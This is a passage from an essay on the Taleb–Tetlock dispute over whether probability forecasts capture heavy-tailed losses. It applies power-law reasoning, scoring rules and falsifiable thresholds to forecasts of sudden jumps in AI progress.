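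*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) shows mathematically how forecasting an event's probability differs from forecasting the resulting loss. Suppose someone estimates the expected loss from events larger than K by multiplying K by the probability of exceeding it. As K grows, this estimate becomes nearly right if losses are thin-tailed, but stays too low if they follow a power law. When the power law's tail exponent α is 1.2, the true figure is six times the estimate, so a person can forecast the probability perfectly and still badly misjudge the loss. In 2020, Taleb and colleagues called the use of forecasting tournaments to assess tails a "masquerade".

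Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' judgment, never to assess tails. The organizers therefore chose questions that would be answered quickly and had an estimated probability between 10% and 90%. They argued that the two programmes complement each other. Better forecasters miss fewer threats at a given rate of false alarms, and policymakers decide how many false alarms to accept. In their illustration, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats raise false alarms in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters.

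Tetlock and his coauthors also questioned how anyone could take precautions without estimating probabilities. Somebody has to decide which disaster stories are too implausible to act on, or any frightening story could block any technology. But they conceded that the benefit of superforecasting methods might shrink toward zero as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested how rare events must be for this to happen. For extreme outcomes, they recommended forecasting whole distributions and using scoring rules such as the logarithmic score.

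In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) denied that the programmes were complementary. Errors in a probability are limited because it lies between 0 and 1, but the sizes of outcomes have no such limit. Under a power law with tail exponent α, the size that outcomes exceed with probability p is proportional to p^(−1/α). Halving p multiplies that size by 1.8 when α is 1.2 and by 4 when α is 0.5. If p is uncertain and could be close enough to zero, the expected size is infinite. Taleb and colleagues also doubted that refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any decision. Tetlock and colleagues had used a more favourable example, a rise from 1% to 10% in the chance of a pandemic.

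The infinite result depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected size is infinite whenever α is 1 or less, but a forecaster with good evidence that p is not close to zero can get a finite answer. The same reply from Taleb and colleagues also contains a formula that partly supports Tetlock:

expected loss above K = K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

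Apart from K, the right-hand side contains only probabilities of exceeding a threshold, so probability forecasts would be enough if they were accurate for every threshold above K. In the jump example, with K at ten years and α at 1.2, the first term is 0.06 years of progress a year and the integral is 0.32. A tournament could eventually test the first term, but most of the integral comes from jumps too rare to test.

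Tetlock is right that probabilities are necessary, but as Taleb points out, success on questions in the 10–90% range is little evidence of skill at the extremes. Forecasters of AI can partly address both points by giving probabilities for several thresholds, such as two, five, ten and thirty years of progress, and stating the tail exponent they assume beyond the highest one.

### What a heavy-tailed forecast must rule out

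A heavy tail can look like an excuse for any result. If nothing unusual happens, the forecaster can say that extremes are rare, and if something enormous happens, that the forecast allowed for it. But a forecast with explicit numbers rules out a good deal. The jump term in the example makes each of these results very unlikely:

- four or more jumps in ten years (1.3%)
- no jump at all in 30 years (4%)
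- two jumps in a row of ten years or more (0.4%)

Allowing for extreme outcomes also doesn't excuse repeated misses in the same direction. In the example, growth alone can't produce more than three years' worth of progress in one year, so any more than that requires a jump. The chance of exceeding three years' worth in each of three consecutive years is at most 0.1%. A forecaster who saw this happen should conclude that the assumed growth rates were wrong, not that three rare events had occurred. The same applies to forecasters whose predictions of AI test scores were too low in one contest after another.

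These tests work only if the forecaster fixes the measure, the past trend, the period and the minimum size of a jump in advance.

Scoring then penalizes forecasters who predict jumps too often. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of a jump loses 0.11 in every year without one, and a forecaster who gives 50% loses 0.69. The shape of the tail is much harder to test with scores. Choosing the power law over the exponential tail loses only about 0.006 in a year without a ten-year jump and gains 5.2 in a year with one, so it improves the average score if such jumps happen more than about once in 800 years. Scores can't establish whether they do within a forecaster's lifetime. The forecaster therefore has to defend the exponent with evidence from other fields and from how AI improves, and state a cap above which the forecast assigns zero probability.
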